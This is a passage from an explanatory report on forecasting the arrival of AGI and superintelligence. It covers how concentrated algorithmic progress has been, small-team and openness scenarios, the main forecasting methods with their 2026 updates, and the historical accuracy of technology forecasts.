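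It is also unclear how many groups have a real chance. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 training innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, which thousands of groups could get. However, the compute used to develop such innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s. Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out unpublished failures and later tests at larger scale, which few groups can afford.

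### How much came from a few large ideas

Averaging over many advances doesn't make progress much easier to predict if one advance outweighs the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated why language models became so much more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took small models, swapped individual methods for older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer methods improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

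Two changes mattered far more at large scale. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, these two changes accounted for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms, and the Transformer alone for 72 percent.

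Shares this unequal leave few contributions to average over. One common way to count the effective number of contributions is to divide 1 by the sum of their squared shares. With shares of 72 and 16 percent and a scattering of tiny ones, the result is less than two, so the gains of those 11 years were at least as concentrated as if they had come from two equal advances. The smaller gains weren't fully independent either. Multiplying the separate gains that the researchers measured in small models gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but using all the methods together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

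Even so, measured progress looked smooth, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about eightfold in small runs, 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023. As companies bought more compute each year, they got more out of an idea they already had, and this appeared in the statistics as steady algorithmic progress. If this is right, much of the regular trend came from the growing budgets of a few large companies, and less of it from averaging across many research groups.

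Small groups may overlook their own best ideas, since a method that matters enormously at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Epoch AI similarly says that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best with a lot of compute.

These results are very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. Even so, the two big changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25 percent. The analysis also ends before reasoning models appeared. It accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, while an earlier study estimated 22,000-fold, and many small advances could make up part of the difference. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers findings like these only weak evidence against projecting past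 algorithmic progress into the future.

Amodei, who can see what happens inside a frontier developer, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes of about twofold, and occasionally of about tenfold. He guessed that together they amounted to around fourfold a year. At that pace, one tenfold gain is worth about 20 months of progress, or nearly 13 of the 1.2-fold gains compounded. A forecaster could therefore do well for years and then be wrong by 20 months because of a single discovery.

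Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks Amodei's figure is far too high. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than a tenfold improvement. He credits much of the remaining progress to better training data and one-off engineering gains, and suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has seen results that companies keep secret. But if Byrnes is right, the many small advances contribute less than people in the industry tend to assume.

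### Could a small team do it alone?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts in 2008 about whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this was unlikely because a powerful mind needs many tools and pieces of knowledge, which many groups would develop and trade. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights mattered most. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He expected that a small team with the right design could likewise go from an unimpressive machine to a superintelligent one very quickly.

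So far, the leading models have come from large companies, and rivals have usually caught up within months, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But Hanson also thought simulations of scanned human brains would probably come first. A single design, the Transformer, can also do more than his picture of many separate tools would suggest, although it had to learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

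Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a version of Yudkowsky's view. He regards the human cortex as a largely uniform learning system whose design is simple enough to fit in the genome. People use it for everything from farming to rocketry, and nobody knows how it works. Byrnes concludes that somebody could still discover a far more powerful way for machines to learn. He believes that this approach will reach superintelligence and that language models, which get most of their ability from imitating human text, never will.

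He also thinks it will need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming chip could train an AI as capable as a human, which would allow tens of thousands of groups to build one. Once the new approach does anything clearly impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow within about two years, after at most about 30 person-years of further research. He says the AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

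If Byrnes is right, trends in spending, chips and test scores are almost useless for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because they measure the wrong kind of AI. The first-arrival model would then include a huge number of groups, and we would have no way to estimate each one's chance. His forecast is "probably 5–25 years", though he adds that nobody really knows.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, which is a reason to doubt that such a valuable method is still waiting to be found. But he points out that it does happen, as with Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI, but it still shows that talented people can fail to solve a problem for more than 150 years. The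 proof also casts doubt on his prediction that language models will remain a routine aid to researchers, like a search engine. AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help find the new approach, in which case progress in today's AI would be relevant to when superintelligence arrives.

Other critics argue that long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will probably have a clumsy version that needs a thousand times as much compute. Companies with huge data centres could run that version first, perhaps combined with a language model, and outsiders would see AI progress speed up a year or more in advance. Evolution is some evidence for this, because it built the brain through small steps that each had to be useful. Byrnes replies that early versions may do nothing existing AI can't already do until nearly all the parts are in place. He compares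 the new approach to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. The critics point out that Go programs as a whole took many years to get from amateur to champion level.

The size of a team matters less to forecasters than whether early versions of its system improve gradually and in public. Even a small team would give plenty of warning if they did. A method that suddenly started to work could surprise everyone, even if it came from a large company. Byrnes gives reasons to expect a sudden jump, but they rest on his view of how the brain works, which he acknowledges most researchers in his field don't share.

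In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new approach and asks how long it might take to find. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, under which something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least another *t* years. The Transformer has been the latest such approach for nine years, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for the next one, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 81. A rule based on a single past interval can't give a much narrower range, and the answer also depends on which past discoveries count as new approaches.

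Alexander thinks the leading companies would then adopt the new approach and quickly train it with their vast computing power. He expects progress to continue at much the same pace from wherever language models stop, so current trends would still be the best guide. This is plausible if the new approach needs a lot of computing power, as the Transformer did, but much less plausible if Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, because then the discoverers wouldn't need the companies.

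### What openness changes

A small team's chances also depend on how much everyone else publishes. If nobody shares anything, each group has to make every necessary discovery itself, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a group's chance of winning to rise faster than its size (*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, 2017). If everyone shares, the winner only has to add one last insight to what all the groups know, and the chance rises roughly in proportion to size. With open research, a team of ten would then have a hundredth of the chance of a company with 1,000 researchers, and a hundred such teams would together be as likely to win as the company. If chances without sharing rise with the square of a group's size, one such team would have only a ten-thousandth of the company's chance.

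Bostrom thought openness would probably speed up progress too, at least when developers chose it freely, because groups would duplicate less of each other's work. He was less sure about forcing every company to share, since companies might invest less in research if they couldn't profit from it. In the first-arrival model, sharing ideas raises both the number of competing groups and each group's chance of success, which shortens the expected wait.

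Openness also keeps more developers close to the front of the race, because they all have the same methods and differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom imagines a leader that needs six more months to make its AI safe. In a close race, a less careful rival could overtake it in that time. But a close race helps forecasters, because no single developer's success or failure changes the arrival date of superintelligence very much. Bostrom suggests that breakthroughs in closed research might be more "lumpy, stochastic, and local", which would make them harder to predict.

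Bostrom distinguishes between openness about methods and openness about capabilities, meaning what a developer's AI can do and what the developer expects it to do next. Publishing methods helps rivals catch up, while disclosing capabilities helps governments and the public prepare and forecast risks more accurately, although Bostrom warns that it might also intensify the race. A company could, for example, keep its code secret and still tell outsiders how capable its unreleased models are.

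## How do forecasters put a date on advanced AI?

Nobody knows how hard it is to build AGI, so forecasters have to estimate its date indirectly. They can count the years of failure so far, work out how much computing power AGI might need, extend a trend in what AI can already do, or ask many people and combine their answers. The best-known forecasts of 2026 mix several of these methods.

### Counting the years of failure

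The method that needs the least knowledge of AI treats every year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century what to expect if every possible chance, from zero to 100 percent, seems equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is

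m / (n + m + 1).

Researchers founded the field of AI at a summer workshop in 1956, so by 2026 they had gone 70 years without building AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12 percent, that they will build it in the next ten years.

The answer depends heavily on the year from which failures are counted. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only in 2012, when large neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, counts 14 failures instead of 70 and gets a 40 percent chance. The length of a trial hardly matters after 70 years (counting in days gives 12.5 percent and counting in decades gives 11), but a trial could also be a fixed amount of research. If researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the past 70, which is quite possible in a field that has grown so fast, then m equals n and the chance is nearly 50 percent.

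Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the main fault of the rule is the 50 percent chance it assigns to the very first trial. Anyone who had applied it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with even odds, and within ten years with a probability of 91 percent. Davidson lets the forecaster choose a more sensible chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1/k, and his other settings are at their simplest, the formula becomes

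m / (n + m + k − 1).

A first-year chance of 1 percent gives a 5.6 percent chance over the next ten years, and a first-year chance of one in 300 gives 2.6 percent. The start date also matters less. With the 1 percent first-year chance, starting in 2012 raises the ten-year figure only from 5.6 percent to about 8 percent.

The obvious weakness of this method is that it ignores everything about AI except that AGI doesn't exist yet. It counts 2026 as one more failure, just like 1975. Its defenders reply that it is only a starting point, which a forecaster should adjust after looking at the evidence. It is still useful as one, because anyone whose forecast for the next decade is close to zero or 100 percent needs to explain why.

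### Comparing computers with the brain

Forecasters who want to use more evidence often start with compute, because it has grown steadily. The most influential forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra used facts about living things to guess how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, methods would improve and budgets would grow, to estimate when someone could first afford the training run.

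Cotra's anchors ranged from about 10^24 to 10^41 operations. The low anchor is the total computation a human brain performs by the age of 32, assuming 10^15 operations a second. The high anchor is her rough estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She spread her probability over these and several anchors in between, and got a median date of about 2050.

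In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that later analyses with newer trends put the central estimate at around 2030. The estimates moved earlier because compute and algorithms had improved faster than Cotra assumed.

In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, also at Open Philanthropy, gave several reasons to put very little weight on this kind of forecast. Estimates of the brain's computing power still varied widely, as they had in Vinge's day; brains don't work much like computers; and most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the main obstacle. Forecasters sometimes added a few years for the difficulty of software, but every such allowance he had seen seemed to be based on intuition. The dates he collected ranged from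 about 2019 to 2087.

Defenders of biological anchors reply that they are meant to bound the date and not to pinpoint it. That is fair, but the bounds are wide. The largest training runs have already passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor by a factor of more than a hundred, and the evolutionary one is still 15 orders of magnitude away. (If effective compute kept growing fifteenfold a year, developers would cover even that distance in 13 years, but budgets can't grow at anything like the recent pace for so long.)

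Newer compute-based models rely less on comparisons with the brain. Davidson's 2023 model treats the compute needed for AGI as an adjustable input and focuses on what happens as AI takes over more of the research. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" estimates how much compute a model would need before nobody could tell its writing from a human's. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

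### Why lower loss doesn't give a date

Models like the Direct Approach depend on scaling laws, which describe how pretraining loss falls as compute increases. A typical one has the form

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b),

where C is compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and researchers estimate a and b from smaller training runs. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next piece of text. If it falls by 0.1, the model typically gives the right continuation about 10 percent more probability than before.

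The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show whether it can run a company or design a better AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, makes this objection in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* It considers attempts to match an amount of compute to human-level intelligence almost purely speculative, and warns that plotting such guesses against a well-measured trend makes them look as solid as the trend.

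A smooth improvement can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 82 percent of the time, so someone who looked only at finished tasks would see a sudden jump.

Sarma and colleagues cite 2023 research which found that many apparent leaps in AI ability disappear when researchers score the probability of a right answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict some abilities if they choose a finer measure. But they first have to learn how that measure relates to the ability they care about, and nobody can do this for AGI because no AGI exists to compare with. MIRI thinks no formal method can calculate the year superintelligence will arrive, but guesses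 that it is probably not far off and would be surprised if it were more than 20 years away.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The other way around this problem is to measure abilities directly and extend the trend. The most widely used trend is in the time horizon of AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs, not by how long the model works, which is usually several times shorter.

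METR has a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from looking up a fact to work that would take a person more than a day. It pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Then, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

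Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and a and b describe the model. The horizon is 2^(a/b), the value of t at which p is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives shorter doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration came from replacing and adding tasks. On the old tasks, the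 doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

Most of the recent speed-up in AI progress is probably real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, including the time horizon, progress sped up when reasoning models appeared, and those models were improving two to three times as fast as others. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several different curves fitted the data about equally well, so Epoch couldn't settle on one growth rate.

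### From 16 hours to a work-year

A forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target to get a date from this trend. METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours in March 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the target is a task that would take one person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, the horizon must double about seven times (log₂(2,000/16)).

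| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Wait if doubling takes 3.5 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | One work-year | 7.0 | 24 months | 49 months |
| 8.5 hours | One work-year | 7.9 | 28 months | 55 months |
| 55 hours | One work-year | 5.2 | 18 months | 36 months |
| 16 hours | One work-month | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16 hours | Ten work-years | 10.3 | 36 months | 72 months |

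With the middle estimate, the forecast date for year-long tasks is March 2028 at the faster pace and April 2030 at the slower one. The starting horizon matters least: the top of METR's interval is more than six times the bottom, but at the faster pace that range moves the date by less than ten months. An error of a factor of two in the starting horizon or the target shifts the date by one doubling time, while the same error in the doubling time can double the entire wait.

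The task length a forecaster chooses as the target affects the forecast date about as much as the doubling time does, because people's targets differ by much more than a factor of two. Nobody knows whether an AI that can do a month-long task half the time could replace a software engineer, or whether it would need to manage tasks that take ten years. A forecaster might also require 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent. If a model's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, the stricter requirement adds 2.3 doublings, or eight to 16 months.

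A small departure from a constant doubling time can change the forecast a lot. If the first doubling takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, AI can do the year-long task after 18 months instead of 24, and its horizon becomes infinite after 35 months. An infinite horizon means that the AI can do anything a person can do, however long it would take the person. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve with shrinking doubling times, but this is weak evidence about how AI will improve once it does more of its own development.

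### What the time horizon leaves out

Several analysts have checked METR's numbers. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, a difference of a month or two in the table above. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which rest on only a few attempts per task or, for some tasks, on guesses. It found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. This is reassuring for people who extrapolate the trend, because the doubling time affects their forecasts far more. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

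Another problem is that a tenfold increase in horizon is not always the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time. But there is little evidence about very long tasks, which are what matter for the forecast. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

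METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and a program can usually score the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap had grown between June and October. A constant 33-fold gap would delay each milestone by five doublings, or about 18 months at the faster pace. A growing gap is more serious, because it means horizons double more slowly in real work.

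Naam's comparison isn't conclusive. He estimated the longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements, he had little data from Anthropic, and employees may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, METR's newest results point in a similar direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

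### Asking many people

A survey avoids having to choose a single trend, since each expert can weigh all the evidence. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The combined answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. But when they asked about the full automation of labour, the 50 percent date was 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, because jobs consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that a question's wording can shift the date by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

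Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly, often about nearer-term events. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81 percent or more, and another quarter said 30 percent or less. Discussion doesn't always narrow such gaps. In an earlier tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of debate.

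Online forecasting platforms let anyone submit predictions and then score them for accuracy. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its forecasters have a good record on short-term questions such as elections, but that doesn't prove they can date an event without precedent. Platforms also have to define AGI so that they can eventually declare a result, and their definitions are easier to meet than most.

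In a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens should cost about as many cents as the event's percentage chance of happening. This works badly over long periods because few people will tie up their money for years to correct a wrong price. At 5 percent interest, even a guaranteed payment of $1 in 20 years is worth only 38 cents today.

How organisers combine answers can matter as much as whom they ask. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. Metaculus takes a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 99 percent chance by 2035 and another gives it 10 percent. The simple average is about 55 percent. Some statisticians prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, because a forecaster who says 99 percent is claiming much stronger evidence than one who says 90 percent. That method gives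 77 percent in this example.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that surveys, markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and that this agreement strengthens the case for earlier dates. (Language models drafted most of their review, and the researchers checked and revised it.) But the methods are less independent than they look. Muehlhauser suspected in 2016 that well-known hardware extrapolations had influenced the experts who answered surveys, and today's forecasters all see the same METR chart. Sarma and colleagues also call the field immature, because it has no AGI forecasts with known outcomes to learn from and few independent checks of its most influential models. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, and not to plan around a single date.

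### Turning guesses into a distribution

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has gone furthest in combining these methods. In its AI Futures Model, a forecaster gives a range for each uncertain input, such as the doubling time or the effective compute needed to automate coding. The model draws a value from every range, simulates how AI develops, and records when it reaches each milestone. After many runs, the share that reached a milestone by a given year is the estimated probability of reaching it by then.

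The table of waits above can serve as a very small version of the model. Suppose the starting horizon is 16 hours, the two doubling times are equally likely, and so are the three targets. The six possible waits are 12, 24, 24, 36, 49 and 72 months, so the median is about 30 months and the chance of reaching the target within about two years is one half. The real model has many more inputs and also allows for AI speeding up the research that improves AI.

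The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first, the model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered this method usable but very weak, because it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

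The simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was twofold, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20-fold uplift. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

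The choice of target matters less here than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20-fold to 32-fold, the figure in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The present level of uplift is a larger source of uncertainty. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at fourfold on average, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's experiment with software developers found only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, and even the higher figure gives May 2029. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, while the employees' estimate may well have been too high. Kokotajlo's own estimate of twofold was a judgement between the two.

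### How one group's dates moved

In April 2025, the AI 2027 scenario described AI automating coding in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The forecasters behind it considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Their AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, gave even later dates, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. They have since moved their dates earlier.

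| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to progress in coding. METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, and the latest models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80 percent horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. The smaller change in August came with the new methods, which to the forecasters' surprise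 gave dates similar to those from the old method.

The largest surprise came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company, although Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland's group took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November below 4 percent.

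All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on it before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Cotra, whose median had once been 2050, reached a similar view from the same report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that simply extending the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year, if each speed-up leads to another. (Whether it does is a separate question.)

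To get their new dates, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of these reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The method is sound if the model is right and an unlikely outcome happened anyway. But when an outcome had a very low probability under the model, the model may be wrong, and then the few matching runs are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues seem to agree, because they looked for mistakes in the model, without reaching firm conclusions, and didn't rely on it alone. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

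### Allowing for a wrong model

Using several methods protects a forecast against the failure of any one of them. In August, each member of the group weighted the three ways of dating the automated coder, and the model combined them. Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. All three depend on present trends continuing in some form, so they would all miss an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

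Forecasters can allow for unknown obstacles by giving more probability to late dates. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent only by October 2070. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in a model that puts AGI before 2035, and otherwise expects a 2 percent chance each year. They would then reach a 90 percent chance of AGI in about 2060, though their median would hardly move. Such long tails reflect doubt about the model more than any particular theory of why AGI might take 40 years. In 2016, Muehlhauser had so little faith in any method that his 70 percent interval ran from ten to 120 years.

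Frequent revision is another safeguard, and the AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter. New evidence should change a forecast, but if the revisions keep going in the same direction, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly. In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times.

The group's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they are easily mistaken for predictions of what will happen. Suppose a milestone has a 70 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The overall probability is 52 percent. Lifland and colleagues would like a slowdown to be much more likely, and in their November forecast they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

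## How reliable have long-range forecasts of other technologies been?

AGI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can say which forecasts of it were right, but many old forecasts about other technologies can now be checked. Researchers who scored them have reported success rates from 14 to 89 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted as a success. In several of the studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about most other fields.

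### A hundred predictions from 1967

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of eight scientists and technologists graded each prediction on a five-point scale. About 45 percent counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade fell in the top two categories. Kahn and Wiener were right about business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, and wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

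About 80 percent of the predictions in computing and communications were accurate, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright's explanation is that these technologies were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters only had to assume the trend would continue.

The authors had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the claims. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that they must have put the items on the first list above 83 percent, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. However, their book also denies that it is trying to predict any particular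 aspect of the future.

Earlier forecasters had a similar record. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with technical expertise did at most slightly better than others, and specialists in the relevant field did no better. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This gives some support to Tyler Cowen's view that nobody foresees the consequences of radical inventions, but it is also a reason not to assume that the inventions themselves are as hard to foresee.

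### Getting the date right

Predicting roughly when something will happen is harder than predicting that it will happen by some distant deadline. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied the harder test to about 300 forecasts in a project for the US Defense Department. A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 could be wrong by up to three years in either direction.

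*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this standard, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. Fye and colleagues tested nine characteristics of the forecasts and found that only how far ahead a forecast looked and the method used to make it made a statistically significant difference. Experts were best at predicting events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate timing. Errors in timing were as likely to be early as late.

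The same team later enlarged the sample to 1,055 forecasts and again found that forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and that short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The team had started with 2,279 forecasts but could verify fewer than half.

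Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a member of the earlier team, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment. Under the same 30 percent rule, 35 percent succeeded. Technology forecasts did about average, at 37 percent, and economic forecasts did worst, at under 20 percent.

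| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Average error in years, if the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

(The averages leave out a few events that missed their dates by more than 23 years.)

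The experts' forecasts succeeded 16 percent of the time, less than the 21 percent Mullins estimated for random guesses. Mullins still concluded that every method did better than guessing, but the statistical test had only failed to show that the experts were worse, which is not evidence that they were better. The experts also lost the advantage they had in the earlier study. About a third of the events they predicted had happened at all, compared with two thirds of those predicted by extending a measured trend.

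These comparisons between methods are weaker than they look, because all but one of the experts' forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. The three documents that extended measured trends had success rates of 68, 43 and 20 percent. A method's score therefore depends a lot on who used it and what they were forecasting.

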